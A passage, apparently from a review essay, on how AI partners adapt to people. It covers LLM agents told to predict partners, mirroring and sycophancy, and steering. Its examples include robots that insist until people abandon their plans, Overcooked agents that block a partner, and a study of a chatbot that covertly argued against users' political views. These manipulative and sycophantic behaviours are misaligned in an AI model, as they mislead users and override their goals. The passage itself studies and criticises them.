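| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 82.3% | 75.2% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model, probably because an agent that can see its partner carrying a cup doesn't need to search for that cup. Success rates barely changed, rising by about 1 percentage point at most and falling by 2 for the smallest model. Agents that could see their partner also received information about whatever the partner could see at that moment, which may explain some of the benefit.

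Exchanging information about objects shortened the tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek, with almost no change in success. But on its own it reduced the smallest model's success rate from 60.9 to 54.3 percent. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model used the objects' locations but did not take into account that its partner was already dealing with them.

Models told to predict succeeded less often in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was the smallest model when it could exchange information but not see its partner. Its success rate rose by 1.9 points, which is well within the range of chance. The researchers ran each combination only once, so any one of the smaller drops is uncertain, but drops in nearly every comparison are much harder to explain by chance.

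Their explanation is that the agents commit too early. For example, the robot predicts that the human will take a plate to the kitchen, so it treats the job as done and moves on. If the human has other plans, the plate stays where it is. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when the agents had to predict, which supports this explanation. They were not getting in each other's way more often, and may have been leaving too much to each other. Predicting also reduced DeepSeek's success less when its predictions were more accurate. With the least information, the robot predicted the type of action correctly 28 percent of the time and success fell by 7.1 points, compared with 49 percent and 2.4 points with the most information.

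The two Llama models did not show this pattern, and the experiment did not test the explanation directly. In the tasks they failed, agents had finished only about half of the work on average, much the same as without prediction. We might expect those tasks to be nearly complete if agents had usually left just one job undone. But leaving out one job in a two-part task would also produce this figure, so it doesn't rule out the explanation.

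### Recognising an action and anticipating the next one

An agent can appear to predict its partner when it is only describing what the partner is already doing. Suppose a person is carrying a cup to a table, where she will put it down. If the robot predicts that she will walk to the table, it has recognised her current action but has not anticipated the next one.

Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore scored the predictions twice. The lenient score counted a prediction as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or the next one, while the strict score counted only the next. The best model named the right type of action about 56 percent of the time under lenient scoring, but its best result under strict scoring was 35 percent. Even when agents knew the location of every object in the house, they never did better than 46 percent on the strict score.

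Seeing the partner also improved the larger Llama model's lenient score about twice as much as its strict score. Much of the gain was in recognising what the partner was doing, which may be all the model needs to avoid duplicating her work.

Thinking about the partner more often did not help either. Without instructions to predict, the agents mentioned their partner in 10 to 53 percent of their planning steps, and the more successful models did so more often. With the instructions, this rose to between 55 and 100 percent, while success fell. Without the instructions, a model may think about its partner when the partner matters, whereas the instructions prompt it to do so at every step.

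The simulated human usually finished last, although the robot did slightly more than half of the work. One likely reason is that many jobs reserved for the human came at the end, such as cleaning a cup after the robot had moved it. Seeing the partner and exchanging information reduced the time the human spent working alone, but hardly changed how the two divided the work.

### Is forced prediction a fair test?

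This result may not apply to agents trained to predict their partners. These agents were not rewarded for accurate predictions or taught when to trust one. The instructions to predict also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions. Each agent could write at most 250 tokens, or pieces of words, at each planning step, and had to fit its reasoning about both itself and its partner within the same limit. Some of the drop in success may therefore have come from having less room to plan.

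The objection is fair, and the study doesn't show whether trained prediction would help. The result is still relevant to a designer who is thinking of adding "first predict what your partner will do" to a prompt, because that is what the study tested. Even when agents had complete information about the objects in the house, prediction lowered success for both of the models tested this way, though by only 0.6 to 1.6 points for the larger one. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and a more capable model with good information might lose nothing by predicting, or even benefit.

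The effect could be smaller with a real person, who would probably be harder to predict. The simulated human ran on the same language model as the robot, so each agent could predict its partner partly from what it would do itself. But the effect could also be larger. Both agents had to predict, so each could leave the same job to the other, and a person who just did the job would prevent this.

TALENTS is the clearest example of a different way to use predictions. It also predicts its partner's next action, and many of its predictions may be wrong. But it compares each prediction with what the partner then does, rather than treating the prediction as something that has already happened. It uses the error to decide which of its strategy types fits the partner best. One wrong prediction usually shifts the weights on these types a little, and the next action can shift them back. The language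 models, by contrast, chose their own action immediately after predicting their partner's, before they could check the prediction.

So the evidence against forced prediction doesn't count against TALENTS, and the success of TALENTS doesn't show that language models should predict more. A fairer comparison would give every version of the agent the same language model and the same space to reason. One version would act on its prediction immediately, another would use its prediction errors to revise its view of the partner, and a third would only watch the partner. The partners would have to be real people, since the results with CooT show how much the ranking of agents can change with human partners.

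## When does adapting to a person become mirroring?

An AI that correctly predicts what a person will do still has to choose how to respond. If an Overcooked player is about to fetch an onion, her partner can usually help most by starting another job. An AI that copied her would fetch an onion too, and they might get in each other's way.

Mirroring means adapting by copying a partner's behaviour or opinions, whether or not this helps the shared task. Some tasks, such as the mirror game, require copying, so a partner that only copies can seem perfectly adaptive until a task requires something else.

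Suppose the pianist playing the melody of a duet gets louder as a phrase builds. Her accompanist adapts by getting a little louder while staying quieter than the melody, but would be mirroring her by matching her volume and drowning out the tune. The same difference can arise when a person writes a sales report with an AI. If she keeps shortening the AI's sentences and it starts to write shorter ones, it is adapting. If she then misreads a table and writes that sales rose when they fell, and the AI adds a paragraph explaining the rise, it is mirroring her.

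### Copying a partner's timing

Musicians can copy each other's timing even when they have a better guide. In *Mutual adaptive timing in interpersonal action coordination* (Nowicki, Prinz and colleagues, 2013), musicians took turns tapping while they heard tones that stood in for an ensemble's rhythm section. Each could have followed the tones and ignored the other, but they tended to take on each other's errors, a pattern called temporal assimilation. Van der Steen and Keller class this pattern as a form of mimicry.

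Suppose one musician taps 20 milliseconds after the tone, and her partner copies 30 percent of her error, so he taps 6 milliseconds late on the next tone. If he compensated by the same amount, he would tap 6 milliseconds early. Both responses put him out of time with the tones, but copying keeps the interval between her tap and his closer to the interval between tones. It is 14 milliseconds too short if he copies her, 20 if he ignores her error and 26 if he compensates. This fits Nowicki and colleagues' suggestion that assimilation may help an ensemble sound cohesive, although in this example it leaves both players late.

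Seeing the partner made almost no difference to assimilation. Musical training does not seem necessary, since *Musical Interaction Reveals Music as Embodied Language* reports that non-musicians also pick up a partner's timing when they take turns tapping. More generally, according to *Alpha oscillations related to self-other integration and distinction during live orchestral performance*, people often build a partner's actions into their own almost automatically, even when it would be better to ignore them.

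An artificial partner need not have this tendency. A program that follows ADAM's equations does only what its gains specify, but a network trained to imitate recordings of people might learn to copy errors as people do.

### How much merging is useful?

Researchers describe partners as balancing self-other integration (building the partner's actions into one's own) with self-other segregation (keeping the two apart). Pianists playing a duet need both, because each has to follow the other while keeping to her own part.

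Kohler, Novembre and colleagues (2022), in *Cortico-cerebellar audio-motor regions coordinate self and other in musical joint action*, studied this balance with 20 pairs of expert pianists. One pianist played a melody in a brain scanner while the other played the bass line outside it. For half of the pieces, they had practised both parts. Before each performance, each pianist received a signal to speed up or slow down in the second phrase, and sometimes the partners unknowingly received opposite signals. When this happened, they were already slightly out of time with each other in the first phrase because they were preparing for different tempos.

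When pianists knew their partner's part, small timing differences between the two players came with more activity in the cerebellum, a region that helps to time movements, and with less adaptation to the partner. Kohler and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards segregation, in which pianists keep their own part separate from their partner's. This helps if the partner has made a mistake, but not if they are slowing down on purpose.

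How much one partner's unsteadiness affects the other may also depend on whether they are doing the same thing. In *Rhythmic Structure Shapes Dyadic Self−Other Representations Through Interpersonal Action Coupling* (Sadaphal, Koliander and colleagues, 2026), 42 pairs of strangers drummed along to pop songs. Sometimes both people played the same rhythm. At other times one played two or three times as many beats as the other, or they played a polyrhythm, such as three beats against two.

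When two drummers played in unison, the more unsteady one was, the more unsteady the other tended to be. The researchers found no such link when they compared each drummer with a randomly chosen person from the study. When partners played different rhythms, the link was much weaker, so one person could stay steady while the other wavered. Sadaphal and colleagues acknowledge that the link could also have been weaker simply because these partners ignored each other. Everyone had a metronome and a video of a dancer to follow, so they could manage without listening to their partner.

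People felt closer to their partner when they drummed in unison. After each trial, they rated how connected they felt on a 100-point scale. When they had separate drums and could not hear each other, their ratings, as estimated by a statistical model, were about 54 for unison, 48 when one person played a multiple of the other's beats and 46 for polyrhythms. Hearing each other made their drumming more closely linked but hardly changed how connected they felt. When they also shared a drum, the estimate for unison rose to about 63, although their drumming was no more closely linked than when they only heard each other. How close people feel to a partner is therefore partly separate from how much that partner influences them.

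The success of Fairhurst and colleagues' moderately adaptive program suggests that a partner can be responsive and still provide a beat of its own, though the study did not measure how far people merged with their virtual partner.

### Does being copied make people like a partner more?

Mirroring might be worthwhile for social reasons even if it does not directly help the task. The best-known evidence comes from *The chameleon effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999). In its first experiment, students took turns describing photographs with two strangers who were secretly working for the researchers. One stranger rubbed their face and the other shook a foot. The 35 students included in the analysis tended to do more of whatever the current stranger was doing, and none mentioned noticing these mannerisms. They also smiled about once a minute with a stranger who smiled, but only about once every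 three minutes with one who did not.

In another experiment, the researchers' assistants copied the posture and movements of some students. Those students liked the assistant more than the others did and thought the interaction went more smoothly. This result is more relevant to designing an AI partner, because the partner does the copying.

A person who copies somebody may also smile more or make more eye contact, so it is hard to tell whether the copying itself improves the impression they make. Virtual reality avoids this problem. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment in which Bailenson and Yee made a virtual character repeat each person's head movements after a delay. Other people met a character that repeated a previous participant's movements instead. People had a better impression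 of the character that copied them.

Hale and Hamilton used the same idea in two studies. People took turns describing photographs with virtual characters that either copied their head and upper-body movements or played back somebody else's. The first study analysed data from 50 people, with a copying delay of one second for half of them and three seconds for the other half. The second analysed data from 40 people of European or East Asian background, who each met four characters, two of each apparent background. In this study, the delay was always three seconds, and the researchers had preregistered their analysis.

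| Average rating | First study, copied | First study, not copied | Second study, copied | Second study, not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

In the first study, only the difference in rapport was statistically significant, and it would not have remained so after correcting for the number of measures tested. The researchers calculated that the second study had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It found that copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed a character's advice in a virtual maze. The rapport data were about 3.7 times more likely if copying had no effect than if it had one.

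Obvious copying may also be a problem. In the first study, 11 of 36 people noticed that a character was copying them when the delay was one second, compared with one of 26 when it was three seconds. Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who noticed from the analysis, so the results do not show how people feel about a partner they catch copying them.

Other evidence is mixed. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* reports that people with schizophrenia and a comparison group felt more comfortable with a character that copied them, but on only one of three questions, and were no more willing to interact with it again. *The spillover effect of mimicry*, by Muniak, Genschow and colleagues, reports two field experiments with 460 people in which being copied by one person made people more helpful towards somebody else. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,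 lists one attempt to repeat the original work, in which people copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing.

People probably copy each other in some ways, and being copied may help in some face-to-face encounters. But Hale and Hamilton's study, the most tightly controlled of these, gives little reason to expect that an AI character will gain people's trust by copying their movements. The study tested only head and upper-body movements, so copying someone's words or facial expressions could have a different effect.

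### When a language model agrees

A language model can match a person's style, preferences or conclusions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI that adapts to people, including one on agents that learn what users want from the edits they make. Such an agent needs to work out why a person made an edit. If she changes "utilise" to "use", it should probably write "use" next time. If she accidentally changes 12 percent to 21 percent, it should point out the mistake.

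Sycophancy is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Training can encourage it, because a model trained to earn high ratings will learn to agree with people if they rate answers that agree with them more highly. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that expressions of certainty or doubt in a prompt change how a language model behaves. Such a change is not necessarily mirroring, since a user who sounds certain may have good reason to be.

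A model that adopts a person's conclusion gives her no independent opinion to check it against, just as a virtual partner with a phase gain of 1 gives her no independent beat.

For example, suppose a person and a model each estimate the cost of a project. Each is typically wrong by £10,000, and their errors are independent. If she averages the two estimates, the result is typically wrong by about £7,100. But suppose the model moves its estimate towards hers before reporting it, and she averages them as before without knowing this:

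| How far the model moves towards her estimate | Typical gap between the two estimates she sees | Typical error after she averages them |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | £14,100 | £7,100 |
| Half of the way | £7,100 | £7,900 |
| 80 percent of the way | £2,800 | £9,100 |
| All of the way | £0 | £10,000 |

The closer the estimates are, the more confident she is likely to feel, even though the model is contributing less. The model can still be right to move towards her estimate. If it moves halfway, its new estimate is typically wrong by only £7,100, because it combines information from both of them. But if she then combines that estimate with her own, she counts her opinion twice. If the model's answer came with a note that it already included her estimate, she could use it as it stands.

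The comparison with timing fails when both partners are wrong. Two musicians who drift from the original tempo may still perform well if they stay together, but a wrong figure is still wrong when two analysts agree on it. Musicians also get feedback at every beat, because they can hear a late note straight away. If a model repeats a person's mistake, their conversation may not reveal it, and the mistake can affect everything they write afterwards.

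### Losing what made the person useful

People can also start to copy the AI. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinct knowledge that made a person a useful complement to the AI. They cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues that combined a mathematical model, experiments and simulations. People's answers became more accurate but also more alike when an AI advised them. In simulations based on the experiments, groups that used the AI were far less effective than groups that did not.

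A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each is typically wrong by 10 units, and their errors are independent. Averaging the estimates cancels most of these errors, so the average is typically wrong by only 1 unit. Now suppose everyone receives the same advice from an AI that is typically wrong by 5 units, and each person averages it with their own estimate. Each person's typical error falls from 10 to about 5.6. But every estimate now includes half of the AI's error, which averaging across people does not cancel, so the typical error of the group's average rises from 1 to about 2.5.

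The people in this example still have their own knowledge but give it less weight. Over time, people might also stop gathering knowledge they rarely use, but it would take longer studies to establish this. Only 11 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review covered more than a single episode of interaction between people and AI.

Partners benefit from knowing different things only if they can use each other's knowledge, and often they don't. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. An AI that preserved a person's independence would not solve this problem if she couldn't tell when to trust it.

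Fügener and colleagues tested personalised advice as one remedy, and it worked well for both individuals and groups. So adapting to people can help preserve the differences between them. For instance, an AI could give each analyst the information she is missing. Merely telling each analyst that she was right would also preserve their differences, but it wouldn't improve anyone's answer.

### The case for mirroring

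Some choices have no independent standard for an AI to defend. A novelist who likes long sentences should not have to argue with her writing assistant about them. If it matches her style, she also doesn't have to rewrite its drafts, and she may enjoy working with it more.

People's enjoyment matters because they can stop using an AI partner they find tiresome. Moghaddam and Alipour describe designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. An AI that challenged every small decision might be accurate and still be a poor partner.

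These are good reasons to follow a person's preferences, but not to go along with her mistakes. The novelist may prefer long sentences and still want to know that a character who died in chapter three is speaking in chapter nine. If she asks for encouragement on a first draft, the AI can save its criticisms for later without telling her that a confused plot makes sense.

Rapport can also develop without copying. The drummers in Sadaphal's study felt more connected when they coordinated more steadily, whichever rhythm they were playing. A partner may therefore be able to build rapport by doing a different job well.

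### A test for mirroring

We can't identify mirroring just by counting how often an AI agrees with a person. As *Mirroring and beyond* points out, two people who follow the same metronome can be highly synchronised even if they can't hear each other. Likewise, a person and an AI may agree because they both read the data correctly.

A better test is to change what the person does while keeping the task the same. In a tapping experiment, researchers could ask both partners to hold a tempo and then secretly tell the person to speed up. They could also give a language model the same data several times and vary only the conclusion the user says she has reached. If the model's answer changes to match hers without new evidence, it is probably mirroring her.

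The test also needs situations in which the AI should follow the person, because otherwise an AI that never changed its mind would pass:

| Situation | A partner that adapts | A partner that mirrors | A partner that never adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rushes when both have agreed to hold the tempo | Keeps the tempo and makes small corrections so she can rejoin it | Speeds up with her | Keeps the tempo |
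| A soloist deliberately slows at the end of a phrase | Slows down | Slows down | Carries on and leaves her behind |
| The person draws a conclusion that the data contradict | Disagrees and shows her the figures | Accepts the conclusion | Disagrees |
| The person points out an error in the AI's calculation | Checks it and changes the answer | Changes the answer | Repeats the answer |
| The person asks for shorter sentences | Writes shorter sentences | Writes shorter sentences | Writes as before |

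Only the first and third rows distinguish adapting from mirroring, and the others detect a partner that is merely stubborn. An expert's opinion can itself be evidence, so the clearest version of the third row uses a question that the data settle completely. The researchers should also let the conversation continue after the first disagreement, because a model might correct the user once and then give in when she repeats her claim more firmly.

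## When does adapting to a person become steering?

When an AI keeps to its own plan instead of mirroring a person, she may change her plan to fit the AI's. Steering means choosing actions because of how they will change a partner's later behaviour or goals. It is hard to identify because partners who adapt to each other always change each other to some extent. A singer may start to linger at the end of phrases if her accompanist always waits for her there, or learn to hurry if he never does. Either way, he has influenced her, even if he was only trying to play in time.

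Influence alone therefore can't be the mark of steering. We also need to know how the AI chose its action.

### Responding, predicting and steering

Let hₜ be what the person does in round t, mₜ what the AI does, and U(mₜ, hₜ) the payoff that the AI is designed to maximise. The AI can choose its actions in at least three ways:

responding: choose mₜ to maximise U(mₜ, h), where h is what she does now

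predicting: choose mₜ to maximise U(mₜ, ĥₜ), where ĥₜ is what she will probably do by round t

steering: choose m₁, m₂, … to maximise U(m₁, h₁) + U(m₂, h₂) + …, where hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, mₜ)

The function f describes how the person's next action depends on her last action and the AI's. An AI that responds or predicts takes her behaviour as given, while one that steers compares the ways she might behave later depending on what it does now.

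Suppose a program is accompanying a singer who is slowing down. A program that responds uses her latest tempo to time the next chord. A program that predicts extends the trend and plays the chord later still. A program that steers might play the chord early because this usually makes her speed up. The predicting and steering programs could have exactly the same model of the singer, since information about how she reacts to an early chord helps a program either to hurry her or to avoid disturbing her.

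*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three similar experiments, each with 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both their action and the machine's, but they could not see what the machine was doing. The machine had its own quantity to minimise, and the two goals partly conflicted.

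In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting its action to lower its own cost, given what the person was doing. When it adjusted slowly, the pair settled where neither could do better by changing only their own action. When it adjusted quickly, the result moved in the person's favour. If the machine responds at once, the person can in effect lead by choosing the movement that produces the most useful response. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, a 2024 paper, also reports that how fast the AI adapts affects where the pair ends up.

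In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person was reacting to it and chose the best rule for responding to somebody who reacted that way. This also made the outcome better for the person and worse for the machine, although the change in people's actions was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, the machine steered the person. It tried two slightly different rules for responding to her, measured how well it did under each, and adjusted its rule in the better direction. After several repetitions, the pair reached the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for the person. She was still making the bar as short as she could, but the machine's rule now determined which movement made it shortest.

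The machine did this without estimating what the person wanted. A machine can therefore steer a person with very little partner model if it can try things repeatedly and measure its own results. An AI that learns by trial and error with people could come to steer them even if nobody designed it to.

### When does insisting pay?

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) gave a robot a simple version of f, the bounded-memory adaptation model. It is called bounded-memory because it assumes that a person considers only the last few steps. If her plan and the robot's don't match, she switches to the robot's plan with probability α, which the paper calls her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own.

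Suppose a person and an AI play repeated rounds in which each chooses either her plan or the AI's. If both follow her plan, they earn 8 points. If both follow the AI's plan, they earn 10. If they choose different plans, they earn nothing, and with probability 0.5 she switches to the AI's plan for all later rounds.

An AI that always follows her earns 8 points a round. If it insists on its own plan, the expected total over N rounds is:

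10 × [N − (1 − (1 − α)ᴺ) / α]

The term after the minus sign inside the square brackets is the expected number of mismatches. When α is 0.5, it approaches 2 as the number of rounds grows.

| Rounds | Following her | Insisting, α = 0.5 | Insisting, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 31 | 19 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| 20 | 160 | 180 | 160 |
| 50 | 400 | 480 | 460 |

With α at 0.5, the AI should follow her if there are 5 rounds but insist if there are 20, even though the person, the payoffs and the AI's model of her are the same. The longer horizon gives the AI more time to make up for what it loses in the early mismatches. A designer who extends an AI's planning from one session to a month of work could therefore unintentionally make it start steering.

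In practice, the AI doesn't know how adaptable the person is. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot considered five possible values of α and updated their probabilities after each disagreement. Suppose the AI in the example thinks it equally likely that she never switches and that she switches half the time. If she keeps her plan after one disagreement, the probability that she never switches rises from 50 to 67 percent. Over 20 rounds, the AI does best to insist once and then give in. Over 1,000 rounds, it does best to insist up to seven times. It gives in only when it no longer expects insisting to improve the total result, so she has to resist for longer if the AI expects to work with her for longer.

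Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their robot in a simulated task in which a person and a robot carried a table through a door. People clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table, and it moved only if the robot chose the same direction. The robot's plan was to turn the table so that its sensors faced the door. By the final round, 57 percent of the people working with this robot had switched to its plan, compared with 26 percent of those who had trained with a robot that learned their preference. People also found the robot more trustworthy than one that always kept to its own plan.

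The robot worked better when it considered the previous three steps instead of only the last one. In a pilot study with the one-step memory, the robot and the person kept switching plans without settling on the same one in 23 percent of cases. When the person returned to her original plan, the robot wrongly counted this as adapting to it, because it had been following that plan a step earlier.

### Whose payoff is it?

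The 8 and 10 in the example may describe what the person values, what the AI's designers value, or something both care about. The formula is the same in each case, but the person may not benefit.

Suppose the AI values its own plan at 10 points, but the person values it at only 6. Over 20 rounds, the AI expects to earn 180 points by insisting on its plan and 160 by following hers. If it insists, she gets about 108 points by her own valuation instead of 160. Her eventual agreement looks like successful coordination in the AI's records, even though she would have been better off if it had followed her.

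In the table-carrying experiment, the researchers decided which plan was better. They also told people that the table started slightly turned towards the other plan, to make that plan more attractive, and excluded anybody who preferred the robot's plan from the start. This was a reasonable way to test whether the robot could change people's minds, but it doesn't show that the robot had found a plan they valued more.

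In a follow-up study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted, then made the other one worth 11 points to the robot and the chosen one worth 10. This represented situations where the robot has information the person lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy. Twelve of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot switched bottles in at least one of three trials, compared with two of the 17 whose robot followed their preference.

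The team's average reward was significantly higher with the adaptive robot. But reward differed only by which bottle the arm reached, so the higher average meant only that more people had abandoned their first choice. People did not trust the adaptive robot significantly less than the robot that followed them, so a person's trust is poor evidence that an AI is pursuing her goal.

The robot also needed an explicit incentive to give way. When two partners carry a table, either can stop it from moving, but here only the robot moved the arm. A robot that maximised the points for the bottles would have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.32 points from its score for each step of disagreement. Three such steps cancelled nearly all of the extra point it could gain by changing the person's mind.

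*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2017 overview, reports that this approach improved performance over one-way adaptation in carrying, navigation and shared control, and that trust was comparable. These comparisons also depend on who decided what counted as good performance.

### Changing how people move and cook

A partner can change how much of a task a person does even if neither of them gets a better result. Al Afif (2024), in *Reach contributions during visuomotor adaptation are differentially influenced by one's virtual partner*, asked 100 people to reach for a target without seeing their hand. After 50 trials, the cursor that showed where they had reached turned clockwise, so they had to aim to the other side. Half of the participants worked alone, some with a turn of 30 degrees and some with 15. The other half all had a turn of 30 degrees but shared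 the cursor with one of two virtual partners, which added its own correction to theirs. The partner's correction, x, followed this rule:

xₜ₊₁ = A × xₜ + B × eₜ

Here eₜ is the remaining error, B is how quickly the partner learns, and A is how much of its correction it keeps from one trial to the next. The fast partner had a B of 0.227 but kept only about 60 percent of its correction. The slow partner had a B of 0.049 and kept 99.8 percent.

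The two kinds of team ended up correcting the cursor about equally well. But the fast partner's help faded as the error shrank, leaving the person to make most of the correction. The slow partner kept what it had learned, and by the end it was making about half of the correction.

Neither program was steering, because each followed a fixed rule for correcting errors and had no model of the person. A therapist who chose the fast partner to make a patient use a weak arm more would be steering, though the patient may have asked for that. Al Afif suggests that the best partner depends on the goals of the therapist or patient, and that the slow one may suit early rehabilitation, when success may help keep people motivated.

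An agent can also learn to change what people do in order to earn more reward. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained Overcooked agents on recordings of people playing together. In one task, soups earned double if the human player delivered them. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the person. In one game, the person then dropped an onion and served the soup instead. No recording showed this strategy, but the agent combined behavior from recordings in which a player put down a plate with behavior from others in which a player picked up one that happened to be nearby.

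In another task, tomato soup was worth double. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until she headed for the tomatoes, and then went back to its own work. In tests with ten people, the agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings. When the partner was a program that always fetched onions, all the agents in this task scored about the same. This suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did, although such short games can't show whether the change lasted.

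These agents had to influence people through their own movements, whereas Mon-Williams and colleagues' network could assign its partner a job. By 2026, Biswas and colleagues' NestRL agent had learned to lead without recordings of people. Its habit of committing to a salad first was harmless because nobody had a reason to prefer one salad over another. If the person had wanted a particular salad, it would have been unclear whose goal the agent was serving by committing first.

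### Changing people's opinions

A chatbot could in principle steer people's opinions in the same gradual way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

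Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small change, about a tenth as large as the change from the open conversation.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. In its group, 40 percent of people never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after five weeks, when only a third had encountered it. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more, so rarity does not fully explain the result. Covert mentions were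 also brief, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Covert persuasion also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The result is reassuring about one kind of covert persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether an AI partner can covertly steer coordination habits. A chatbot can argue about a political topic only when the topic comes up, while a virtual partner that plays a tone every 500 milliseconds can influence a person's timing 120 times a minute. People also correct their phase automatically, without deciding whether they agree with the partner. And a person loses nothing by ignoring a chatbot's argument, but giving way in a joint task brings an immediate reward because the table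 moves or the soup gets served.

Coordination habits may also be easier to undo. A person who learns to wait for one accompanist might stop as soon as she sings with another. Researchers could test this with long studies, but few exist. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only seven of the 50 works they reviewed involved people and AI adapting to each other.

The comparison between covert and open persuasion has limits too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of the 21 points may fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and about 60 percent of the initial effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden aim can have a lasting effect when something else, such as payment, ensures that the conversation happens. The instructions in the main experiment were also deliberately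 restrained, and Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade might have made it more effective.

### When is it acceptable to lead?

One view is that leading is a normal and often welcome part of joint action. Couple dancers expect one partner to lead, and an ensemble may play better when somebody holds the tempo. On this view, the AI in the example is just a confident partner whose plan yields 10 instead of 8.

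But a dancer who follows has usually agreed to follow. The person in the example has chosen a different plan, and the AI lets rounds fail until she abandons it. The comparison with dance works if she has asked the AI to lead or agreed to try its plan. Otherwise, the comparison applies equally to an AI that helps her earn 10 and to one that earns 10 for somebody else while she gets 6.

A second view accepts influence if it is open and directed towards the person's own goals. In the example, if she really values the AI's plan at 10, the AI can tell her so. If she believes it and switches at once, they earn 200 points over 20 rounds, compared with 180 if the AI silently insists. Even if the explanation takes a whole round, they earn 190. Silent insistence is better mainly when an explanation is impossible, too slow or unlikely to persuade her. If she understands the explanation and still refuses,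 the AI should consider that it may have the payoffs wrong.

People sometimes need to try a plan before they can tell that it's better, and a singer can't stop for an explanation in the middle of a phrase. An AI could ask her beforehand whether she would like to try something different for a few rounds. A harder problem for this view is that the AI may not know her goals. Hong and colleagues similarly say of their own agents that influence can help people find better strategies, but can do harm when the agent misunderstands what they value.

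The strictest view is that any optimisation over a person's future preferences is suspect. Suppose a person values the AI's plan at 6 at first, but would get used to it and later value it at 9. An AI that judged success by her later ratings could justify insisting on its plan, even though by her present values it should follow her. It could raise its score by changing her preferences rather than satisfying the ones she has now.

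This is a serious objection to using later satisfaction as the only measure of success. Taken literally, though, the view would rule out teaching a music pupil to enjoy difficult pieces. It also isn't always clear when a preference has changed. The person in the example may switch only to avoid more failed rounds and still prefer her own plan. And even under a ban on steering, an AI could still change people, as Al Afif's partners did by following simple rules. The ban would only remove the AI's incentive to look for ways of doing so.

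The second view seems the most useful starting point, with the third as a warning about how to measure a person's goals. An AI may lead, but we should be able to say whose goal it is leading towards, whether the person knows it is leading, whether she can refuse and whether she can go back.

### Checking for steering

The first thing to check is whether the goal the AI is pursuing came from the person. Designers can ask each person what they want before the AI can influence them, and judge the result by that answer unless the person later chooses to revise it. Designers can also let people set the AI's behaviour directly. In *Controllable Complementarity*, a 2025 study of a shared workspace, people judged their AI partner more predictable and more effective when they could encourage or discourage particular behaviours.

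Designers can check disclosure by asking whether the AI's strategy would still work if it explained what it was doing. An agent that leaves a plate beside a person could say "I'm leaving this here so you can serve", and the person would probably still pick it up. In the table-carrying experiment, some people who adapted to the robot knew that it was insisting but not why, and invented reasons, such as that it might be unable to move backwards. In the bottle experiment, the researchers gave people a partial warning by telling them that the robot might not follow their inputs.

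Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not guarantee that they can resist being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, even though most people believed the label. People who see such a label learn who wrote the message but not what the writer is trying to achieve, so a clearer warning might be more effective.

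A joint task makes it easier to test whether a person can refuse. Researchers can pair the AI with someone told never to switch, then count how many rounds fail before the AI gives way. They should repeat the test with a longer horizon, because the AI in the example insists once over 20 rounds but up to seven times over 1,000. With a fixed limit on mismatches, the person's right to refuse would not depend on the AI's calculations. The kind of pressure also matters. A person loses nothing by ignoring a plate on the counter, but she can't fetch an onion while an agent stands in the way.

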